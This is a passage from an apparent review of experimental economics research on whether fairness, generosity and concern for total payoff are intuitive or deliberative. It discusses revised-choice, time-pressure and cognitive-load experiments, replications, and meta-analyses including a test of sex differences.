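Results from some individual games also suggest a shift toward self-interest. In two of the sequential games, second players could split 800 equally or keep it all, and more of them kept it all after reconsidering. Both options had the same total, so concern for efficiency gave them no reason to share.

### How often first answers stand

In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021) asked how many people need deliberation to reach their final answer.

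This team did more than the other two to make the first answer intuitive. In seven experiments with about 800 people in all, participants had 2 to 6 seconds, depending on the experiment, to give their first answer, and had to keep a pattern of crosses in memory while they chose. They then saw the same problem again without the memory task. In four of the experiments they had to wait at least 10 seconds before giving a final answer, and in the other three they could take as long as they liked.

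Three experiments used dictator games with 100 points to divide and options such as (61, 39) and (51, 49). Two used the ultimatum game, in which participants decided whether to accept an unfair offer, and two used a game in which pairs could put points into a common pool that grew by 20 to 90 percent. The researchers label one answer in each game selfish and the other prosocial. The table shows how many final answers of each type differed from the person's first answer.

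| Game | Prosocial answer | Its effect on the total | Final selfish answers that were reversals | Final prosocial answers that were reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Near-equal split | None | 8–15% | 20–28% |
| Ultimatum game | Reject an unfair offer | Destroys it | 6–21% | 9–23% |
| Common pool | Contribute | Raises it | 16–25% | 18–25% |

Of the people whose final answer was selfish, at least 72 percent had already given that answer under pressure, and the same was true of those whose final answer was generous. Bago and colleagues concluded that selfish and generous people mostly have different intuitions, and that deliberation rarely creates the difference. In control questions where fairness and self-interest favored the same option, between 77 and 97 percent of participants chose it, which shows that their first answers were not guesses.

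The ultimatum game comes closest to making people choose between equality and efficiency, since rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. In the first ultimatum experiment, slightly more people switched to accepting than to rejecting. In the second, 23 percent of final rejections had started as acceptances, while 6 percent of final acceptances had started as rejections. These results give little support to the idea that reflection leads people to choose the larger total, although some people may reject offers to punish the proposer.

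### Do the results conflict?

The three teams agree on how often people change their minds. In the dictator games of Kessler and colleagues with rates of 2 or more, about 16 percent of answers changed, while sharing rose by 5 points, so about 11 in every 100 answers must have switched to sharing and about 6 away from it. Roughly a fifth of the people who ended up sharing had therefore first kept the dollar. In the Warsaw game with (400, 400) and (375, 750), 13 of the roughly 48 people who ended up choosing the larger total, or 27 percent, had first chosen the equal split. Both proportions are within the range that Bago and colleagues found.

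Most people who choose the larger total do so within a few seconds. This rules out the strict version of the view that efficiency takes thought, in which nearly everyone who chooses the larger total first has to overcome an impulse toward equality. The looser version, in which extra time moves a minority toward the larger total, remains consistent with this.

The teams seem to differ more on which way people move, but people had different reasons to move in each team's games. In Bago and colleagues' dictator games, people always divided 100 points, so coming to care more about the total would have given them no reason to change their answer. In the first of these experiments, about as many people switched toward the fairer split as away from it.

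In the first of Bago and colleagues' common-pool games, 10.6 percent of answers changed from contributing to not contributing and 6.1 percent changed the other way, although contributing raises the total. This looks like a stronger contradiction of Kessler and colleagues' results, but the games had different exchange rates, and the effect of time may depend on the rate. If the pool grows by 20 percent, a person who contributes 100 points gets 60 back and the other person gets 60, so the contributor pays 40 to give 60, a rate of 1.5. If it grows by 60 percent, the contributor pays 20 to give 80, a rate of 4. Four of the eight versions had rates of 4 or more, where Kessler and colleagues found that people gave more with time, and two had rates below 2, where they gave less. Bago and colleagues combined all eight, so changes in opposite directions could have partly canceled out. Separating the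 results by how much the pool grew would test whether they did.

Researchers also disagree about why people revise their choices. Kessler and colleagues think people's preferences change as they deliberate, while Bago and colleagues think a few people have two intuitions of nearly equal strength and need extra time to choose between them.

Evidence from all three teams suggests that people mainly revise close decisions. Participants in Bago and colleagues' first four experiments had rated the decisions they later changed as harder. In Warsaw, people changed their answers less often in games where nearly everyone agreed. Kessler and colleagues looked at 239 people who kept the dollar at low rates and gave it up from some rate onward. At the two rates on either side of that switch, people took about a second longer to give their first answer. They were also 12 percentage points more likely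 to change it than at other rates, where they changed less than 6 percent of their answers. Evidence accumulation models predict this pattern. It doesn't rule out a separate deliberative process, but people near their switching point could change their answers without one.

### The limits of comparing two answers

A revised-choice experiment compares each person's first answer with their own later one, so a difference between fast and slow people cannot look like an effect of time. The method still depends on the first answer being intuitive and the last one being deliberate.

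The first answers in Kessler and colleagues' experiment may not have been especially intuitive. The typical person gave one after 3 or 4 seconds, with no second task to distract them, and other participants took about as long when they could answer at their own pace. These untimed participants also shared about as often in the dictator games as people did in their first answers, which Kessler and colleagues took as a sign that first answers were not random. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is too wide to show whether untimed choices are closer to people's first answers or to their last. If they are closer to the first, most ordinary experiments measure something near intuition. That would fit the hint in Capraro and colleagues' results that making people wait changes their choices more than hurrying them does.

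A drawback of the stricter conditions is that Bago and colleagues excluded between 10 and 27 percent of answers because people had missed the deadline or forgotten the pattern. Including the answers from people who forgot the pattern did not change the results.

People may also stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would make revisions artificially rare. To check, Bago and colleagues had separate groups answer each game only once, without pressure. These groups' choices were within about 7 points of the final answers in the main experiments. This rules out a large distortion, but not one the size of the changes Kessler and colleagues found, which are only about 5 points.

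When a randomly drawn second determines payment, someone who wants to share part of the money can keep the dollar for half the minute and give it up for the other half, which is like tossing a coin between the two outcomes. Their last answer would then differ from their first even though their wishes had not changed. Allowing only one revision, as in Warsaw, does not prevent this.

People may recognize that a rate of 10 is good only after they have seen worse rates in a series of similar questions. On the first question in Kessler and colleagues' experiment, giving at a rate of zero fell by an estimated 13 points over the minute, but giving at a rate of 10 rose by only 1. However, one question per person is too little data to rule out a rise as large as the 7 points estimated for the last five questions of each game.

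Giving people more than a minute to think about fairness does not necessarily change their choices more. Kessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which waiting a whole day had no effect on generosity. *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions* describes an experiment in which 322 people divided resources among others, choosing between an equal allocation, one with a large total and one that was best for the poorest person. They then thought about similar decisions alone or discussed them in pairs, and made the original choices again. Thinking alone did not shift their choices. Discussion led to fewer equal allocations, as the view that equality is intuitive would predict, but people moved toward helping the poorest, and the change lasted at least five months.

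## Whether hurried people split equally when sharing wastes nothing

In one of the six choices, (16, 4), equality conflicts only with self-interest, because both options total 20. Haste did not change how often Persson and Tinghög's participants split equally in this choice. Most research on whether fairness is intuitive concerns choices of this kind.

In the standard dictator game, the chooser divides a sum however they like, and the recipient gets every dollar the chooser gives up. An earlier version of the review by Capraro cites a survey of 616 such experiments, in which people gave away 28 percent of the money on average. The most common choices were to give nothing and to give half.

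### Why a fixed total asks a different question

When the total is fixed, the equal split is usually the generous option. A person who takes (10, 10) instead of (16, 4) gives the stranger 6 points. When the alternative is (10, 18), the equal split is the ungenerous option, because it leaves the stranger with 8 fewer points and the chooser with no more. An intuitive preference for equality would therefore make hurried people more generous in the first choice and less generous in the second.

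In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, when the total is fixed, anyone whose β (the dislike of being ahead) is above 1/2 prefers an equal split to one that puts them ahead, such as (16, 4). This holds whatever the total and however far ahead they would be. The three choices that set equality against efficiency depend only on α, the dislike of being behind, which has no effect when the total is fixed. A person can have a high α and a low β, or the reverse.

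The next table shows how hurrying should change the share of equal splits under four ideas about the quick response.

| What hurried people are like | Alternative is (16, 4) | Alternative is (10, 18) |
|---|---|---|
| They favor equality | more equal splits | more equal splits |
| They favor their own payoff | fewer equal splits | no clear change |
| They dislike being behind | no change | more equal splits |
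| They care less about the total | no change | more equal splits |

Finding no effect when the total is fixed would count against the first two ideas but not the last two. It would also fit Kessler and colleagues' proposal that time to reconsider makes people care more about the total, which in the formula moves β toward 1/2. Someone whose β goes from 0.3 to 0.4 still keeps the larger share of a fixed sum, and someone whose β goes from 0.8 to 0.6 still splits it equally.

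Researchers often cite results on one question as evidence about the other, partly because "fairness" can mean an equal split in both cases. In many experiments, the total also changes with the size of the gift. Capraro reviewed the two kinds of game separately because a gift that brings the recipient more than it costs the giver raises the total, so a generous choice could reflect concern for the recipient or for the total.

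### Fast choices are sometimes fair and sometimes selfish

The phrase "fairness is intuitive" became well known through a response-time study of that title by Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2014). They found that people who decided quickly in a dictator game tended to be fairer, even after allowing for cognitive ability and how quickly people generally decide. The journal version appeared in 2016, and Tinghög and colleagues give its sample as 1,508 people. They also describe an earlier study by Piovesan and Wengström (2009), in which the faster choices of 74 people tended to be more selfish.

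The larger study's result is less likely to be due to chance, but the study's size does not explain why fair choices were fast. As in the experiments by Krajbich and colleagues, the fast choice will be the one that most people in the sample find easy. Both results may therefore be accurate for the people studied without showing what anyone's intuition is. Controlling for a person's general speed does not solve this, because how hard a choice is depends on how much that person likes each option.

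### Deadlines

Experiments that impose a deadline avoid part of this problem. In the simplest test, by Jarke and Lohse, people chose between (5, 5) and (8, 2). Capraro reports that time pressure had no effect, but the test had only 58 participants. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2018), in *Altruism, Fast and Slow?*, converted the results of many such experiments to a common scale, on which a positive number means people gave more when researchers promoted intuition. They estimated the effect in Jarke and Lohse's test at 0.17 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.68, so the test could have missed a large effect in either direction.

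Larger experiments also found little effect of time pressure. Capraro lists a study of a large representative sample of Norwegians in which time pressure did not change how much people gave. Time pressure also had no effect in the standard dictator game that Kessler and colleagues used.

Tinghög and colleagues tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each person decided four times whether to keep a sum of money ($2.50 in the United States) or give all of it to a charity, such as UNICEF or Doctors Without Borders. One group had 7 seconds to decide, and the other had to wait 7 seconds before deciding. Hurried people gave the money away in 44.1 percent of decisions, and people who waited did so in 46.3 percent (p = 0.37). Judging from the reported test, the data are compatible with hurrying having any effect from lowering giving by about 7 percentage points to raising it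 by about 3, so a strong generous impulse is unlikely.

In a separate session, they also used a puzzle about jellybeans to check whether this sort of time limit affects intuition. People imagined drawing a bean from either a bowl of 100 with 9 percent winners or a bowl of 10 with 10 percent winners. The small bowl offers the better chance, but the large one holds more winning beans. Of those given 7 seconds to answer, 34 percent chose the large bowl, compared with 18 percent of those who had to wait 20 seconds. The shorter wait in the charity decisions may have had a weaker effect.

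This experiment is better evidence about generosity than about equality, because participants could only keep the money or give it all away. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, keeping a sum X is worth X(1 − β) and giving it all away is worth −αX. Giving is better only if β is greater than α + 1, which their original limits on the parameters rule out. The people who gave must have cared about something outside the formula, such as what the charity would do with the money.

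Merkel and Lohse, who accounted for how hard each choice was, also found no consistent rise in fair choices under time pressure. Fromell and colleagues list 250 participants in this study and estimate effects on generosity of +0.15 and +0.19 standard deviations for the two levels of time pressure, neither significantly different from zero. The total was not fixed in these games. Capraro notes that giving cost the giver more than the recipient gained in some games and less in others, and that time pressure had no effect in either case.

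How experimenters present the money may also matter. Gärtner (2018) gave 1,349 people dictator games with a time limit. According to Capraro, time pressure made them more selfish when there was no default, but had no effect when either the selfish or the generous option was the default. In other experiments, Banker and colleagues (2017) tired participants with a task that required self-control. Tired participants gave less than others when they started with the money, and took less when the recipient started with it. The researchers concluded that tiredness made people more inclined to leave things as they were, not more selfish or more generous.

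### Remembering digits while sharing

The experiment in *Affect and fairness*, by Schulz and colleagues (2014), gives the clearest support for an intuitive preference for equal splits. Its roughly 136 participants chose between equal and unequal splits in 20 small dictator games. According to Capraro, the total was 100 points in ten of the games and 94 in the other ten. While choosing, some participants listened to a series of letters and pressed a button whenever they heard one that had occurred two letters earlier. These participants chose the equal split more often than those without the letter task. Fromell and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.29 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.63. Because the interval includes zero, the evidence is weaker than the original conclusion suggests.

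Hauge and colleagues (2016) did not find the same effect. In their experiments, 348 people remembered a seven-digit number while deciding how much to give or, in some versions, take. Fromell and colleagues included five comparisons from these experiments, with estimates ranging from −0.27 to 0.13, and none differs significantly from zero. The study that found the effect used a different task, and keeping track of a stream of letters may occupy people more than holding one number in mind.

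Tinghög and colleagues also tested cognitive load on 311 students at Linköping University. Some watched a seven-minute video before deciding, while ignoring words that appeared on the screen. Others also held two seven-digit numbers in memory while deciding. Students under load gave the money to charity in 61.5 percent of decisions, and the rest did so in 63.1 percent (p = 0.73). With a sample this small, the experiment could have missed a rise of about 8 percentage points.

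As with deadlines, load may affect people differently even if it doesn't change the average. Cornelissen and colleagues (2011) found no overall effect of load on how much 430 people gave. But load increased giving among people classified as prosocial in a separate task, and did not affect the others. The increase among prosocial people resembles Chen and Krajbich's finding that time pressure made generous people more generous.

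### An effect that changed direction

In *Learning from (Failed) Replications*, Kessler and Meier describe repeating their own experiment. Students at the University of Pennsylvania received $3 and could give any part of it to the American Red Cross. Some had to remember three letters (low load) and others nine (high load). In the original study, students under high load gave more than twice as much as those under low load. Kessler and Meier had already written a paper titled *Deliberative Reasoning Constrains Charitable Giving* when their first attempt to replicate the result failed.

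The researchers had run the original study fourth in an hour-long session of unrelated studies, but the replication first. They suspected that this difference mattered, so they arranged three more replication attempts to test it.

| Study | Place in session | Students | Average gift, low load | Average gift, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | fourth | 102 | $0.51 | $1.12 |
| Replication 1 | first | 70 | $0.73 | $0.66 |
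| Replication 2 | first | 63 | $1.02 | $0.79 |
| Replication 3 | fourth | 101 | $1.03 | $1.35 |
| Replication 4 | first | 69 | $1.19 | $0.90 |

Load raised giving in both studies that came fourth and lowered it in all three that came first. This dependence on order was statistically significant across all five studies (p = 0.004). The evidence for it was weaker in the three replications that Kessler and Meier ran after forming their hypothesis (p = 0.05 for the average gift and p = 0.02 for the chance of giving anything).

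The original result was also partly due to unusually small gifts under low load. Students in that condition gave 51 cents in the original study and between 73 cents and $1.19 in the later ones. Students under high load gave $1.12 in the original study, well within the range of the later studies.

Kessler and Meier suggest that the letters may occupy the mind more fully when people are already tired, or that load may affect generosity differently depending on what people did before. Students also answered CRT puzzles during the experiment, and among those who could give to the Red Cross, load lowered scores more when the study came late in the session. That supports the first explanation, but the pattern was not significant when the researchers included students from related versions of the study. Within each study, they did not randomize whether it came early or late in the session, so other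 differences between the sessions could have contributed.

If the order of unrelated studies can reverse an effect, one experiment with a hundred people cannot establish whether generosity is intuitive. The same caution applies to single experiments that found no effect.

### Pooling the experiments

The published version of the analysis by Fromell and colleagues (2020) combines 60 experiments with 12,574 people in 12 countries. The experiments used time pressure, cognitive load, tasks that tire self-control, and *priming*, in which researchers encourage people to rely on intuition or reasoning, for instance by having them write about a time when intuition served them well. In every experiment, people could give money to someone else only at a cost to themselves.

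Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations on average, with a confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041. In a choice where half of people share, these limits correspond to a fall of about 3.5 percentage points and a rise of about 2. The average effect of each of the four methods was also close to zero.

Individual results still varied. Thirteen of the 60 experiments had statistically significant results, eight toward selfishness and five toward generosity. If intuition never affected giving, we would expect about three significant results by chance. Either intuition has real effects that depend on the circumstances, or researchers were more likely to report significant results. Fromell and colleagues favor the second kind of explanation. They found no sign that the amount of money, the country, the type of participant or the use of a charity made a difference. They found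 mixed evidence for Banker and colleagues' proposal that promoting intuition increases generosity when the other person holds the money at first.

This analysis provides little evidence about the trade-off between equality and efficiency, because it includes both games in which giving raises the total and games in which it doesn't. It also leaves out choices in which helping costs nothing or benefits both people. That excludes (10, 18) and (11, 19), two of the three choices in which haste made Persson and Tinghög's participants more likely to take the equal split. A finding that intuition has no average effect on costly giving is therefore compatible with their result.

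The more recent meta-analysis by Capraro (2024) is consistent with this. Its main conclusions list a dislike of getting less than others as an intuitive response, but not an impulse to share an advantage.

### Whether women are intuitively more generous

In *Social Heuristics and Social Roles* (2016), Rand, Brescoll and colleagues proposed that an average effect near zero hides a difference between women and men. They argued from the social heuristics hypothesis that women benefit more from being unselfish, because others expect it of them and penalize them when they fall short, and so it becomes a habit. They therefore expected women to be quick to give, but not necessarily men.

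They combined 22 dictator-game experiments with 4,366 people, including 13 unpublished experiments of their own. Promoting intuition raised the share of the money that women gave by 3.8 percentage points (confidence interval 1.9 to 5.7). The share that men gave fell by 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). In three of the experiments, participants also described their own personalities. Deliberation reduced giving more among women who described themselves in traditionally masculine terms, such as "dominant" or "independent", than among other women.

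Fromell and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed these experiments without the few that deceived participants. But in 32 newer experiments, promoting intuition slightly lowered giving by both women and men, by about 0.07 standard deviations each, and neither change was significant. Across all 50 experiments, promoting intuition had no effect on women (−0.008) and slightly lowered giving by men (−0.079, p = 0.002), but the difference between the sexes was not significant. It had been significant in the 2018 draft, which had data by sex from only 26 experiments.

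Even if the theory were correct, it would not explain why haste mainly affected women in Persson and Tinghög's experiment. Haste made women less willing to choose the larger total, which in the experiment's three choices meant letting the stranger get ahead. A habit of unselfishness should have made hurried women more willing.

### Does choosing between oneself and others tire people?

Fromell and colleagues also tried a test that would work even if some people are intuitively generous and others intuitively selfish. If a person's intuition and deliberation favor different choices, choosing should take willpower and leave less of it for the next task.

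The researchers paired 396 students at the University of Nottingham. One student in each pair made the decisions, and half of these 198 choosers were in each of two conditions. In one condition, each of 16 choices was between an option that paid the chooser more and one that paid the other person more, such as (9, 1) or (7, 5), with the chooser's payoff in pounds listed first. In the other condition, the researchers swapped the other person's payoffs, giving (9, 5) or (7, 1), so that the same option was better for both. Then all the participants spent five minutes on the *Stroop task*, in which people see the name of one color printed in another and must report the color of the print.

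People who had faced conflicts rated the choices as harder than the others did (3.1 against 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and more uncomfortable (4.1 against 1.1). They gave 146 correct answers in the Stroop task and the others gave 149, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

This is weak evidence against a dual-process account. The small difference was in the direction such an account predicts, and the experiment could detect only an effect about twice that size. Fromell and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 450 choosers in each condition to detect the smaller one. The test also assumes that people have a limited store of willpower, which researchers dispute.

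### Cooperation

The best-known experiments on intuition and generosity study cooperation. They cannot isolate a preference for equality, because contributing also raises the total and depends on what people expect of others. The 2012 finding by Rand, Greene and Nowak that people who decide quickly contribute more is also uncertain. A preregistered replication in 2017 pooled 21 studies, and according to Capraro, hurried people cooperated more only if the researchers excluded those who missed the deadline.
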